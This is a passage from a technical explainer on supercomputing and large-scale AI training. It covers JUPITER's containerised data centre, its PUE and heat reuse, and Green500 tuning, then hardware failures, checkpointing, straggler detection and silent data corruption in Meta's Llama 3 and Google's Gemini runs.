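Thomas Lippert, who heads the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, told The Next Platform that the data centre takes about eight months to build, including three or four for the slab, while a conventional one takes two to four years. The eight months do not include the power supply. Getting permits for a transformer and building it takes about two years in Germany, and the grid operator also had to replace the transformers that feed the campus. Jülich signed the contract for the containers in January 2024, and JUPITER first passed an exaflop/s in November 2025.

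The cost saving is harder to establish. Eviden promised "significantly" lower costs, and Benedikt von St. Vieth, who was responsible for building JUPITER, called the containers faster and cheaper. But when The Next Platform asked Lippert whether they cost more or less than a normal data centre, he laughed, called it a very good question and talked about flexibility. The project's €500 million budget does not show whether the containers saved money either. About €273 million of it went to the manufacturers for the computer and five years of support, while the federal research ministry financed the containers, according to Helmholtz's *Next Milestone for JUPITER* (2024).

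The flexibility of containers has some value. Jülich built a hall for air-cooled machines in 2004 and had to refit it in 2010 and again in 2018 as cooling methods changed. With containers, it can buy just the capacity one machine needs and replace the whole unit later. Centres in Garching and Stuttgart still chose custom buildings, which last longer and are easier to connect to a campus heating system.

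### PUE in practice

A site with a computing load of 20 megawatts draws 28 megawatts at a PUE of 1.4 and 22 megawatts at 1.1. The 6-megawatt difference comes to about 53 gigawatt-hours a year, or €10.5 million at the €0.20 per kilowatt-hour that Suarez and colleagues give for German industry. At a PUE of 1.1, the same 6 megawatts could power about a third of another JUPITER.

JUPITER has no settled PUE yet. *Energy Consumption*, from DKRZ, the German climate computing centre in Hamburg, explains that the figure needs at least a full year of operation because cooling depends on the weather. JUPITER was still completing its build-up in September 2026. The best guide is Jülich's older machines. In 2024, infrastructure used 10% of the Jülich centre's power, which implies a PUE of about 1.11. At that PUE, JUPITER's overhead during HPL would be about 1.8 megawatts.

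PUE also depends on whether it covers a single machine or the whole data centre. DKRZ estimates a PUE below 1.1 for its supercomputer Levante, while infrastructure takes 13% of the whole centre's power, which implies 1.15. By the same calculation, all eight centres in the survey already meet the PUE of 1.3 that German law requires of existing data centres by July 2030.

PUE can also get worse when a site saves electricity. Fans inside a server count as computing equipment. Suppose air-cooled servers draw 20 megawatts, including 2 for their fans, and the rest of the building draws another 2. The PUE is 22 ÷ 20 = 1.10. If liquid cooling removes the fans and nothing else changes, the site draws 20 megawatts instead of 22, but its PUE rises to 20 ÷ 18 = 1.11. Switching off idle chips has the same effect, because pumps and transformers keep drawing some power however little the chips do.

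PUE does not account for water use or the source of the electricity. A site can lower its PUE by evaporating water instead of running chillers, so some operators also publish their water use per kilowatt-hour. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) gives 0.07 litres per kilowatt-hour for Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer with 30 °C inlet water and a PUE of 1.21. At that rate, 20 megawatts of computing would use about 12 million litres a year. Jülich's supply contract specifies renewable electricity, which does not affect JUPITER's PUE.

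### What happens to the heat

PUE treats useful heat as waste. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) models a Swedish computing centre that installs a heat pump to warm its university campus for half the year. The heat pump needs electricity, so the PUE rises from 1.03 to 1.33, although the campus buys less district heating. A corrected measure, which *The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing in the ATLAS experiment* (2025) sets out, subtracts the heat that others use:

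energy reuse effectiveness = (total power of the site − reused heat) ÷ power that reaches the computing equipment

Jean Zay reuses 37% of its energy as heat for the local network, so its score is 1.21 × 0.63, or about 0.76. The formula overstates the benefit, because it counts a kilowatt-hour of heat in lukewarm water as equal to a kilowatt-hour of electricity.

Low temperature is the main obstacle to reusing waste heat. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) mentions liquid at 60 to 80 °C from exascale systems, but JUPITER's water leaves at little more than 40 °C. That is warm enough to heat a modern office, but German district heating networks usually run at close to 100 °C, so a data centre needs heat pumps to supply them. At TU Dresden, three heat pumps with a combined capacity of 3.9 megawatts turn supercomputer heat into as much as 24,000 megawatt-hours of district heating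 a year.

The other obstacle is limited demand, since large centres often produce more heat than the buildings around them can use, even in winter. In 2024 Jülich planned to reuse an average of 3.6 megawatts, or 24% of the total. Schöne was premature in writing, before the machine was complete, that heat recovery already made it "the greenest computer in the world". Matthias Papra, who runs the campus energy centre, says in Helmholtz's *One of 48,000* that "Exaheat", the plant that will use JUPITER's heat, is in final planning. Until it runs, most of the heat presumably leaves through the coolers on the roof.

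### Why small copies beat JUPITER on the Green500

In June 2026 the top three machines on the Green500 all had JUPITER's design, with the same chips, racks and type of network. JEDI, a 48-node test system that Jülich built before JUPITER, had led the list a year earlier. TOP500 attributes the pattern to size. More nodes need more network equipment and spend more time waiting for one another.

Size explains only a small part of the gap, however. The Green500 lets a site submit a separate HPL run tuned for efficiency. JEDI's normal run reached 4.50 petaflop/s at 67.3 kilowatts, and its tuned run reached 3.79 petaflop/s at 52.2 kilowatts, according to its TOP500 entry. The tuned run was 16% slower but used 22% less power. Slower clocks save energy because they let a chip run at a lower voltage, and power depends on both clock speed and voltage. In *Building JUPITER*, Herten, Badwaik and Bode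 (2025) attribute JEDI's score to "many tricks" and note that JUPITER had "no dedicated run".

The first column of figures below divides each machine's listed HPL speed by its listed power, and the second gives its Green500 score.

| | HPL speed ÷ listed power (gigaflops per watt) | Green500 score |
|---|---|---|
| JEDI | 67 | 72.7 |
| KAIROS | 66 | 73.3 |
| JUPITER | 63 | 63.3 |
| ROMEO-2025 | 62 | 70.9 |
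| Levante GPU extension | 61 | 69.4 |

The two columns differ for every machine except JUPITER, which suggests that the other four machines' scores all come from tuned runs. JUPITER is in the middle of the first column, ahead of two machines about a hundredth of its size. An earlier run on a smaller part of JUPITER, in June 2025, reached only 60.6 gigaflops per watt, which is further evidence against size as the main cause.

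Size probably matters more because larger machines are harder to take out of use for tuning. The owners of KAIROS, which has 16 nodes, can try many settings overnight, while each trial at Jülich would take almost 6,000 nodes away from users.

### Warm water in AI data centres

Supercomputer centres adopted warm-water cooling early because they buy thousands of identical nodes at once, which makes custom plumbing worthwhile. Jülich has used direct liquid cooling since 2012. *iDataCool* (Meyer, Ries and colleagues, 2013) describes a machine in Regensburg that was cooled with water as hot as 70 °C and used the heat to drive a chiller for other equipment. AI clusters are just as uniform, and their chips now produce too much heat for air cooling.

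The GB300 racks on which Reflection trained Beam draw roughly as much power as a JUPITER rack, but they hold 72 GPUs rather than 192 superchips, so each chip gives off more than twice the heat. This makes warm water harder to use:

chip temperature = water temperature + chip power × thermal resistance of the cold plate

With water at 36 °C and a cold plate with an illustrative thermal resistance of 0.04 degrees per watt, a 680-watt chip would run at 63 °C and a 1,400-watt chip at 92 °C. To cool the second chip to 63 °C, an operator would need water at 7 °C or a cold plate with about half the resistance. In 2024, Suarez and colleagues saw the industry moving towards colder water as racks passed 150 kilowatts and headed for 200 or more, and they warned that chillers might return.

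NVIDIA has since relied on better cold plates. In January 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the new Vera Rubin rack draws about twice the power of its predecessor but still accepts water at 45 °C, so data centres can do without chillers. That is warmer than JUPITER's supply, but it is NVIDIA's limit, and operators may still choose colder water to keep chips cooler or to serve other equipment in the same hall.

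Commercial firms were already using containerised data centres when Jülich adopted the idea. Sun Microsystems had announced one in a shipping container in 2006. Heat reuse may spread more slowly than containers, because it depends on having users for the heat nearby.

### AI work on JUPITER

Jülich bought JUPITER mainly for simulation. Two of the 12 application benchmarks it used to compare bids were AI programs, one for language models and one for text and images. The machine is still a capable AI cluster. Herten and colleagues list 989 teraflop/s per superchip in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives 2.3×10^19 FLOP/s for the whole machine, about a ninth of Colossus in March 2025. At 40% utilisation and with no failures, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy all of JUPITER for four months. The peak in FP8 is about 47 exaflop/s. The 70 exaflop/s reported in the press must be based on a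 mode that most training does not use, in which the chip skips half of the numbers because they are zero.

JUPITER's exaflop run lasted two hours and seven minutes, and no single job is likely to get the whole machine for that long. Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, inferred from the TOP500 entry that the run used all 5,884 nodes, but doubted that any ordinary job could do so, since some nodes are nearly always broken. Herten and colleagues give the run's node count as 5,735, so even the record run seems to have left out 149 nodes.

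*4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) describes training models of the atmosphere on JUPITER and the Finnish machine LUMI, with access to about 5,200 nodes. The models estimate how uncertain their own predictions are. One of the larger JUPITER versions has 2.4 billion parameters, about half a percent as many as Beam. NVIDIA reports that researchers also use JUPITER to map the human brain at the level of cells. The best-known result so far is a simulation of the whole Earth system on a 1.25-kilometre grid, which ran on 20,480 superchips, covered 145 days of climate per day of computing, and won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for climate modelling.

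Start-ups and smaller companies can now also apply to train models on the machine through the JUPITER AI Factory, one of several such centres in Europe. Jülich plans a separate inference module, JARVIS, which Fraunhofer's *Europe's AI Booster* describes as a cloud platform that will include experimental European technology.

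## Meta's Llama 3 run: hardware failures and checkpoints

Training a large model takes far longer than JUPITER's two-hour record run. In 2024 Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 language model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The training needed 3.8×10^25 operations, which would have taken 67 days at the 400 teraflop/s each GPU achieved, even without failures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the failures over 54 days of the run, and many later papers on failures in AI clusters start from its numbers.

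### What stopped the job

The job stopped 466 times in those 54 days. Meta planned 47 of the stops, for example to upgrade firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours.

| Cause | Unexpected stops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU's fast memory (HBM3) | 72 | 17% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Other GPU faults, including silent data corruption | 48 | 11% |
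| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a node | 32 | 8% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

The shares here are calculated from the paper's counts. The paper prints 30.1% for faulty GPUs, which does not match its count of 148. Based on the counts, GPU problems caused 64% of the unexpected stops, not the 58.7% given in the paper's text.

A GPU was more than 30 times as likely as a CPU to stop the job. Each node has eight GPUs and two CPUs, and the CPUs caused only two stops in the whole period. The GPUs' fast memory caused 72 stops, compared with two from the nodes' ordinary memory.

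Even so, Meta reports an effective training time (a measure similar to goodput) of more than 90%. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

### From three hours to thirty minutes

The Llama 3 figures give a failure rate per GPU:

16,384 GPUs × 3.09 hours = about 50,700 GPU-hours per failure

Spread evenly, each GPU would stop the job once in 5.8 years. If a larger job has the same rate per GPU, then on 100,000 GPUs:

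50,700 GPU-hours ÷ 100,000 GPUs = 0.51 hours, or about 30 minutes

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, extend the same calculation to 600,000 GPUs, where a failure would come every five minutes.

This assumes that GPUs fail independently and at a constant rate. If they do, the chance that a job runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time between failures. A job like Llama 3 would run for a full day without a failure about once in 2,300 attempts. A job on 100,000 GPUs would run for an hour without one about once in seven attempts.

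The best test of whether the time between failures falls in proportion to the number of GPUs comes from two Meta research clusters, RSC-1 with about 16,000 A100 GPUs and RSC-2 with about 8,000. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 11 months and 4 million jobs. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs use 128 times as many, so dividing by 128 predicts 8.9 hours between failures, and the measured figure was 7.9 hours. The data cover jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs, so figures for larger jobs are projections.

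The rate per GPU, however, varies a lot between machines. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 nodes a day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the company Lablup, reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs. For older runs, the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites more than 40 interruptions in two weeks for Meta's OPT model on 992 GPUs, and one or two GPU failures a week for the BLOOM model on 384 GPUs. The table converts these figures to the same unit, assuming eight GPUs per node.

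| Job or cluster | GPUs | GPU-hours per failure | Implied interval at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 992 | under 8,300 | under 5 minutes |
| RSC-1 | about 16,000 | 29,500 | 18 minutes |
| BLOOM (GPU failures only) | 384 | 32,000–65,000 | 19–39 minutes |
| Lablup's B200 cluster | 504 | 39,000 | 23 minutes |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 50,700 | 30 minutes |
| RSC-2 | about 8,000 | 82,000 | 49 minutes |
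| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 83,500 | 50 minutes |

The sources count failures differently, so small differences mean little. Encouragingly, the job in the last row ran for about 2.5 hours between failures, compared with 3.1 for Llama 3, despite using twice as many GPUs. Meta had worked on specific faults and isolated malfunctioning GPUs, and the share of interruptions caused by faulty GPU computation fell to 7%. GPU memory became the main cause, at 23%.

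The constant failure rate is the weaker assumption. On RSC-1, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days within a year. The main cause was a driver bug in late 2023, file-system problems in spring 2024 and bad network links on a handful of nodes that summer. Some of the increases appeared only because new health checks detected faults that had previously gone uncounted. New hardware also tends to fail more often at first. *SIGMA* (2025), from Microsoft Research, reports that on a cluster of a new type of accelerator, jobs using more than 1,440 chips had a median of 2.67 hours between failures. Within months, a job on 2,048 of these chips ran for over 79 hours without interruption.

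The same nodes often fail repeatedly, so failures are not independent. In Lablup's cluster, three of 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a node from a job. Large machines can also have problems that small ones don't. Lablup and its partners found a storage bottleneck at 60 nodes that had not appeared in tests on two to four nodes.

For 100,000 GPUs on mature hardware, 20 to 50 minutes between failures therefore seems a fairer estimate than exactly 30.

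### How often to save

A job that saves checkpoints rarely has to repeat a lot of work after each failure, while one that saves constantly spends its time saving. Suppose the job pauses for s minutes to save a checkpoint every τ minutes, and a failure comes every M minutes on average. Saving takes up a share s/τ of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so the job repeats τ/2 minutes of work per failure:

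lost share ≈ s/τ + τ/(2M)

The first term falls as τ grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives s/τ² = 1/(2M), and so

best interval τ = √(2sM)

lost share at that interval = √(2s/M)

Engineers call this the Young–Daly interval, after papers by Young in 1974 and Daly in 2006. The approximation works best when the time to save a checkpoint and the interval between checkpoints are both much shorter than the time between failures.

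The job also needs R minutes to restart after each failure. If M counts only running time, each cycle lasts M + R minutes, so the share of useful time is (1 − √(2s/M)) × M/(M + R). The last column below assumes a restart takes ten minutes.

| Time between failures | Time to save | Best interval | Lost to saving and repeated work | Useful time after restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% | 85% |
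| 3.1 hours | 5 seconds | 6 minutes | 3% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 1 minute | 8 minutes | 26% | 56% |
| 30 minutes | 5 seconds | 2 minutes | 7% | 69% |

By this formula, a one-minute pause for every checkpoint would alone have taken up slightly more than 10% of the Llama 3 run's time. Meta reports losing less than 10% in total, so its pauses must have been shorter.

Saving checkpoints faster does not shorten restarts. With five-second saves and a failure every 30 minutes, a job would have to restart in about a minute to reach 90% useful time. Restarts also tend to get slower as jobs grow. Lee and colleagues project that restart time will rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, while the time between failures will shrink in the same proportion. Each doubling of the number of GPUs would then quadruple R/M, the ratio of restart time to time between failures. At 600,000 GPUs, they expect a job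 might spend over an hour restarting for every five minutes of running. This is an extrapolation, and no one has reported a job of that size.

### Faster saves and restarts

A checkpoint of Llama 3's largest model is about 4 terabytes, at about 10 bytes per parameter. Meta's storage can sustain 2 terabytes a second, which would allow a save in two seconds, but thousands of GPUs start writing at the same moment and briefly saturate the storage. Lablup's cluster had storage rated for writing at 250 gigabytes a second, but checkpoint writes averaged only 16% of that rate, and requests queued on their way to it.

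The usual remedy is to save in two stages:

1. Each GPU copies its part of the state into its node's ordinary memory, which takes seconds.
2. Training resumes, and the node writes the copy to shared storage in the background.

A node that fails loses the checkpoint in its memory, so some systems keep a second copy in another node's memory. After a failure, the job can then reload the newest state without waiting for storage.

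Salpekar and colleagues timed the other parts of a restart on up to 98,000 GPUs, though they could do only a few runs at that size.

- Finding a replacement node takes up to five minutes if the job gives back all its nodes and asks for a new set.
- Setting up the network connections between GPUs takes 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000.
- The first training step takes several minutes, because the software has to load data and compile code. A normal step takes about 20 seconds.
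- Starting the software and loading the checkpoint takes roughly the same time at any size.

Spare nodes remove most of the first delay. Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin (2026), in *AIReSim*, describe how this works in a simulator that two of them built at Meta with a university colleague. A job that needs 4,096 nodes might start with 16 extra nodes idling as "warm standbys", much as AuroraGPT's jobs do. Further spares run other work until they are needed, so the job has to wait for them to become free.

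The number of spare nodes needed depends on how long repairs take. The Llama 3 run had 7.8 unexpected stops a day. If every stop sent one node to a three-day manual repair (an illustrative value from the simulator), about 23 nodes, or 1.1% of the machine, would be out at any time. A machine six times as large would have six times as many nodes in repair, but still 1.1% of the total. Unlike the time lost to restarts, the share of nodes needed as spares therefore does not grow with the machine. Automated repair, as on Aurora, reduces the number of spares needed.

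A job cannot restart until the operators notice that it has stopped. *SIGMA* describes jobs that hung for more than 30 minutes before the communication software timed out. Faster detection and automatic recovery cut the average recovery time on that cluster from 2.5 hours to under ten minutes. Lablup's cluster also restarted jobs automatically, with a median wait of 11 minutes between attempts. Only four of 12 series of automatic restarts succeeded, since restarting does not help if the underlying fault remains.

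### Keeping bad nodes out

On Meta's research clusters, software checks each node every five minutes for problems such as GPU errors, dead network links and missing file systems. If it finds a serious fault, it removes the node immediately and restarts its jobs elsewhere. If the fault is minor, it waits until the current job has finished before removing the node. The checks overlap so that one can catch what another misses. Meta tuned them to avoid false alarms, and fewer than 1% of successful jobs ran on a node that failed a check.

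Some nodes pass every check but repeatedly crash jobs. Kokolis and colleagues call them lemon nodes and look for them by counting each node's repair tickets, distinct GPU error codes and failed jobs. Researchers who ran jobs had kept their own lists of nodes to avoid, but these did not correlate strongly with actual failures. The automated search found 40 lemon nodes. The 24 on RSC-1 made up 1.2% of the cluster, but 13% of each day's jobs ran on them. Once they were removed, the share of large jobs (512 GPUs or more) that failed dropped from 14% to 4%. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the clusters' failure rate was changing anyway, so removing the lemon nodes may not explain the whole drop.

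On Microsoft's new accelerators, many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any training began, which suggested that some nodes were already faulty. The scheduler now assigns jobs only to nodes that have passed a validation test.

These measures seem to work well up to tens of thousands of GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report 95–97% effective training time for the 32,000-GPU job, which still used ordinary synchronous training. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 97% for ByteDance over three months on 9,600 GPUs. It also cites about 44,000 failures in the same period, or one every three minutes, so most of them presumably happened in other jobs.

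### Finding the slow nodes

A straggler is harder to find than a dead node, because nothing reports an error. Liu, Patni and colleagues (2026), in *Guard*, describe several kinds from Amazon's production training:

- A GPU that warmed from 50 to 77 °C lowered its clock from 1.93 to 1.38 gigahertz, a drop of 29%.
- When a GPU's network adapter failed, the communication software quietly sent its traffic through another GPU's adapter. The job kept running, but each step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4.
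- Poor CPU settings cost up to 15% of training speed, although the GPUs were healthy.

Standard tests miss such faults because they run briefly and mainly check that the hardware gives correct answers. Amazon's system compares step times, temperatures and network traffic between nodes while a job runs, and tests suspect nodes separately under a realistic load. Liu and colleagues report that the system cut variation in step time between runs from 20% to 1%.

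Salpekar and colleagues locate stragglers by measuring how long each GPU spends in collective operations. The slowest GPU spends the least time there because it arrives last, when the others are already waiting. If the job hangs, their software traces which GPUs are waiting for which others until it reaches one that isn't waiting for any other. The team tested the software by injecting about 1,500 faults that caused hangs in jobs of several hundred GPUs, and it identified the right node in 97.8% of cases.

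It is unclear how much of the problem comes from hardware. Lin and colleagues found that faulty hardware was seldom the cause at ByteDance. Lablup's report cites another study in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow components, which delayed them by 35% on average. The two studies probably looked at different jobs and used different definitions.

A slow network link does not always need to be replaced. *MCCL* measures the speed of each path during training and sends data around the slow ones. Switching routes took 12 milliseconds on an eight-GPU prototype. The main result, training up to five times as fast when links degrade, comes from simulations.

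### Training on without the failed group

At 100,000 GPUs, Meta decided that faster restarts would not be enough, so it changed the training method to let most of the GPUs continue after a failure. Large jobs already divide the GPUs into several groups, each with a full copy of the model and its own share of the text. Meta's test used 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, spread over four nearby buildings.

1. A GPU fails, and its group drops out. The other groups notice when the exchange of gradients has not finished after 60 seconds.
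2. The 11 healthy groups repeat the step if necessary and carry on.
3. Meanwhile the broken group gets a replacement node and restarts.
4. It copies the current state of the model directly from the memory of healthy groups.
5. In its first step back, it contributes a gradient of zero. It still receives the total from the others and applies the same update, so it ends the step with an identical model.

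The standard communication software cannot easily add or remove members, because it is controlled by the GPUs, which handle complicated decisions poorly. Meta wrote a replacement for the exchange between groups, in which CPUs make the decisions and GPUs move the data. The replacement was about as fast as the original, and the new method did not slow training when all 12 groups were working.

Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this raises effective training time from 44% to 80%. The 44% figure assumes a failure every 18 minutes, with ten of those minutes spent restarting, and leaves out repeated work. The 80% figure assumes that each failure stalls the whole machine for only three minutes, and that it runs on 11 groups for the other seven minutes.

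The measured stall was longer. Dropping the failed group took about three minutes, and readmitting it another 100 seconds. The team traced 90 seconds of this to a bug and a feature that smooths power use, and found fixes for both, but had not yet repeated the test. With the measured stall, the same calculation gives 72%.

The 18-minute figure also looks pessimistic. It matches RSC-1's failure rate, while the team's own 32,000-GPU job implies about 50 minutes. At that rate, ordinary restarts would give 80% and the new method 93%. The gain of 13 percentage points is still worth having, since it equals nearly 13,000 of the 98,000 GPUs, but it is much smaller than the headline figure.

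Whenever a group is missing, the model learns from less text in that step. To test whether this does harm, the team trained smaller models on 256 GPUs and repeatedly removed groups, in the harshest case three at once for 4,000 steps. The training curve fluctuated, but the final models were about as good as those from undisturbed runs. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that this is unproven for a model with trillions of parameters.

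With smaller groups, each failure would take less capacity out of training, but every group has to hold the whole model, so each GPU in a smaller group needs more memory for it. Meta settled on 10 to 20 groups. One broken GPU in the test therefore still took more than 8,000 others out of training for about ten minutes.

Lee and colleagues propose to avoid the loss of data as well. Each group also holds other groups' shares of the text in reserve. If one group fails, the remaining groups compute its share, so the step's total is unchanged. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this cut training time by 40–50% compared with running several copies of everything. But each step needs two to three times the normal computation, which makes sense only if failures would otherwise waste more than half of the machine's time.

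## Google's Gemini runs: undetected errors and training across several sites

Most faults in Meta's Llama 3 run stopped the job, so the operators knew about them. A faulty chip can also return a wrong number and keep running, which is called silent data corruption. Google has described how it dealt with this while training Gemini, its family of AI models, on its own TPU chips in several data centres at once.

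### Wrong numbers without an error message

Memory chips usually store extra bits that reveal an error, but most arithmetic circuits have no such check. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traces most silent corruption in large runs to hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after long use. In synchronous training, the all-reduce spreads a wrong gradient to every copy of the model within one step, and the next checkpoint saves the corrupted weights.

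Google expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first generation of models. Meta counted six such events over 54 days of its Llama 3 run, or one every nine days. Both figures leave out any corruption that nobody noticed.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that some faults look like harmless noise, while others cause a short spike in the loss (the model's prediction error), push the parameters permanently off course, or produce NaNs that spread through the model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* compares real faulty nodes with healthy ones running the same job. The loss stayed similar, but the parameters drifted apart. A normal loss curve therefore cannot rule out corruption, although the drift may not make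 the model worse, since different sets of parameters can perform equally well.

### Repeating a step to find the faulty chip

If a healthy machine always produces the same bits from the same inputs, operators can find a fault by running a step twice. This takes some work to arrange, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Google's compiler therefore fixes the order of operations in advance. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the scheme Google used for that model:

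1. A central program watches the training metrics and flags any step that looks suspicious.
2. The machine immediately repeats that step.
3. Each chip computes checksums, short summaries of its intermediate results, and the program compares them between the two runs.
4. If a chip's checksums differ, the program removes that chip from the job.

On earlier runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours, and Google then had to redo every step that might be corrupt. The new scheme takes a few minutes. Google repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats were caused by real hardware corruption, or about one step in 6,700. If a step took ten seconds (an illustrative value), a corrupt one would come every 18 or 19 hours. The other 94% of repeats were false alarms, but each required only one extra step.

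The scheme misses corruption that leaves the metrics looking normal. It also misses mistakes that a chip makes every time, because both runs then give the same wrong answer. Google's newer Ironwood chip has hardware that helps with both problems, according to Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*. Its matrix units run self-tests with built-in patterns, before and during service. Its vector unit repeats randomly chosen operations on a different part of the circuit, in slots that would otherwise be idle, so a permanent defect shows up as a mismatch. Jouppi and colleagues report that this does not slow the chip and has found defective chips that every other test missed.

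Small errors remain hard to catch. *TrainSDC* (2026) tests a method that recomputes part of each training step and flags suspected errors so that the step can be repeated before the model updates. On two models of about a billion parameters or fewer, the method caught 41–43% of injected faults that corrupted ten numbers and 78–86% of those that corrupted 100,000. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps.

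### Why one bad chip removes 64

A TPU pod is a group of thousands of directly linked chips. Each chip connects to six neighbours in a three-dimensional torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined. Google builds the grid from cubes of 4×4×4 chips, because 64 chips and their 16 host computers fit in one rack. Electrical cables connect the chips inside a cube. Optical fibres run from each cube's six faces to 48 switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to connect any cube to any other.

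The switches can replace a whole cube but cannot rewire the inside of one. A dead chip or link leaves a hole in the grid, so the large job loses the entire cube. The cube's remaining chips can still do smaller work. An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes, or 9,216 chips. Jouppi and colleagues explain that this is deliberately more than a round number, so that the pod can run four jobs of 32 cubes each and still have 16 spares.

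Vasudev and Pichika (2026), in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, explain how many healthy cubes Google can promise. If each of n cubes is healthy with probability p, independently of the others, then:

P(at least k healthy) = Σ, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cubes out of n. Google looks for the largest k that keeps this probability at 95% or more, and arrives at 130 of the 144 cubes, or 8,320 chips. A value of p = 93.5% reproduces that result:

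- Average number of healthy cubes: 144 × 0.935 = 134.6
- Chance of at least 130: 95.2%
- Chance of at least 131: 91.4%
- Chance of all 144: 0.006%

Without the switches, a job that needed the complete pod could almost never run, even though the individual parts are quite reliable. For a cube to be healthy 93.5% of the time, each chip, with its share of hosts and links, must work 99.9% of the time. Blocks of 8×8×8 chips made from the same parts would be healthy only 58% of the time.

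Google promises 125 cubes at the 99% level, while the formula with p = 93.5% gives 127. Perhaps Google added a margin, or perhaps cubes sometimes fail together because they share power, cooling or switches. The formula does not account for such joint failures.

The promise covers 130 cubes, and the other 14 add about 11% to that number. This is within the range given in Prabhudev and Ketkar's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*, which says companies can end up buying 10–20% extra hardware as a buffer against failures.

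### Continuing with fewer slices

A slice is a set of cubes that work as one unit, and a large run uses many slices, each with its own share of the text. Google's *What happens when one machine dies* describes an elastic version of training in which a hardware failure gives the program an error it can handle instead of crashing it. The program can then wait for a replacement, or reload the last saved state onto the surviving slices and continue with a smaller batch until the missing slice returns.

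Gemini 2.5's training lost tens of seconds per failure by continuing without the failed slice, whereas waiting for healthy machines had taken ten minutes or more. Training ran at about 97% of full throughput while the slice recovered, so one slice was probably about 3% of the system. In Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs, losing one group removed 8% of the system.

The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. *Gemini 2.5* attributes about half of the remaining time to reconfigurations after hardware failures, and the rest to rare cases in which the elastic method itself failed. If each reconfiguration took 40 seconds, failures interrupted the run about every 20 minutes. At that rate, waiting ten minutes after each failure would have wasted a third of the run.

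Jouppi and colleagues list goodput of 97% for Gemini 1.0 and 93% for Gemini 2.5, but the Gemini 1.0 figure counts only useful new steps, while the Gemini 2.5 figure also includes repeats and rollbacks made while debugging the model. These were about 4.5% of the steps computed for Gemini 2.5, and excluding them lowers its goodput to about 89%.

### What the sites have to exchange

Google trained both Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 2.5 synchronously across several data centres. It split the model among chips within a pod, where the links are fastest, and gave each pod its own share of the text. Then only gradients have to travel between pods, once per step.

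The distance between the sites is unclear. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* noted in 2025 that neither the number of sites used for the first Gemini model nor the distance between them was known. For Gemini 2.5, Jouppi and colleagues mention "multiple regions", while Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes nearby buildings.

Two things determine how long an exchange takes:

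time to synchronise = data to send ÷ bandwidth + distance × 5 microseconds per kilometre

A company can buy more bandwidth, but the second term, the delay, depends on the speed of light in glass and is small only over short distances. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial link between two sites 83 kilometres apart, where the one-way delay is about 0.4 milliseconds.

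Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, analysed a much larger hypothetical training run that would use 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity. The sites would be connected in a ring by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and the model would have 72 trillion parameters.

- Data between neighbouring sites: 72 trillion × 16 bits = 1.15×10^15 bits per step
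- Sending time at 6 petabits a second: 0.19 seconds
- Delay: 4,800 × 5 microseconds = 0.024 seconds
- Total: about 0.22 seconds, against about 5 seconds of computing per step

Even if none of the exchange overlapped with computing, the run would take less than 5% longer. The network would need 30 times the bandwidth of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that it would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

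The weak point in this calculation is the five-second step, which depends on a batch of 1.1 billion tokens still being efficient. Epoch AI extrapolates this from smaller experiments. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. At that size, each step would take about 0.28 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange would nearly double the length of the run unless it overlapped with computing. More fibre would shorten the exchange, but not below the 0.024-second delay.

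### Synchronising less often

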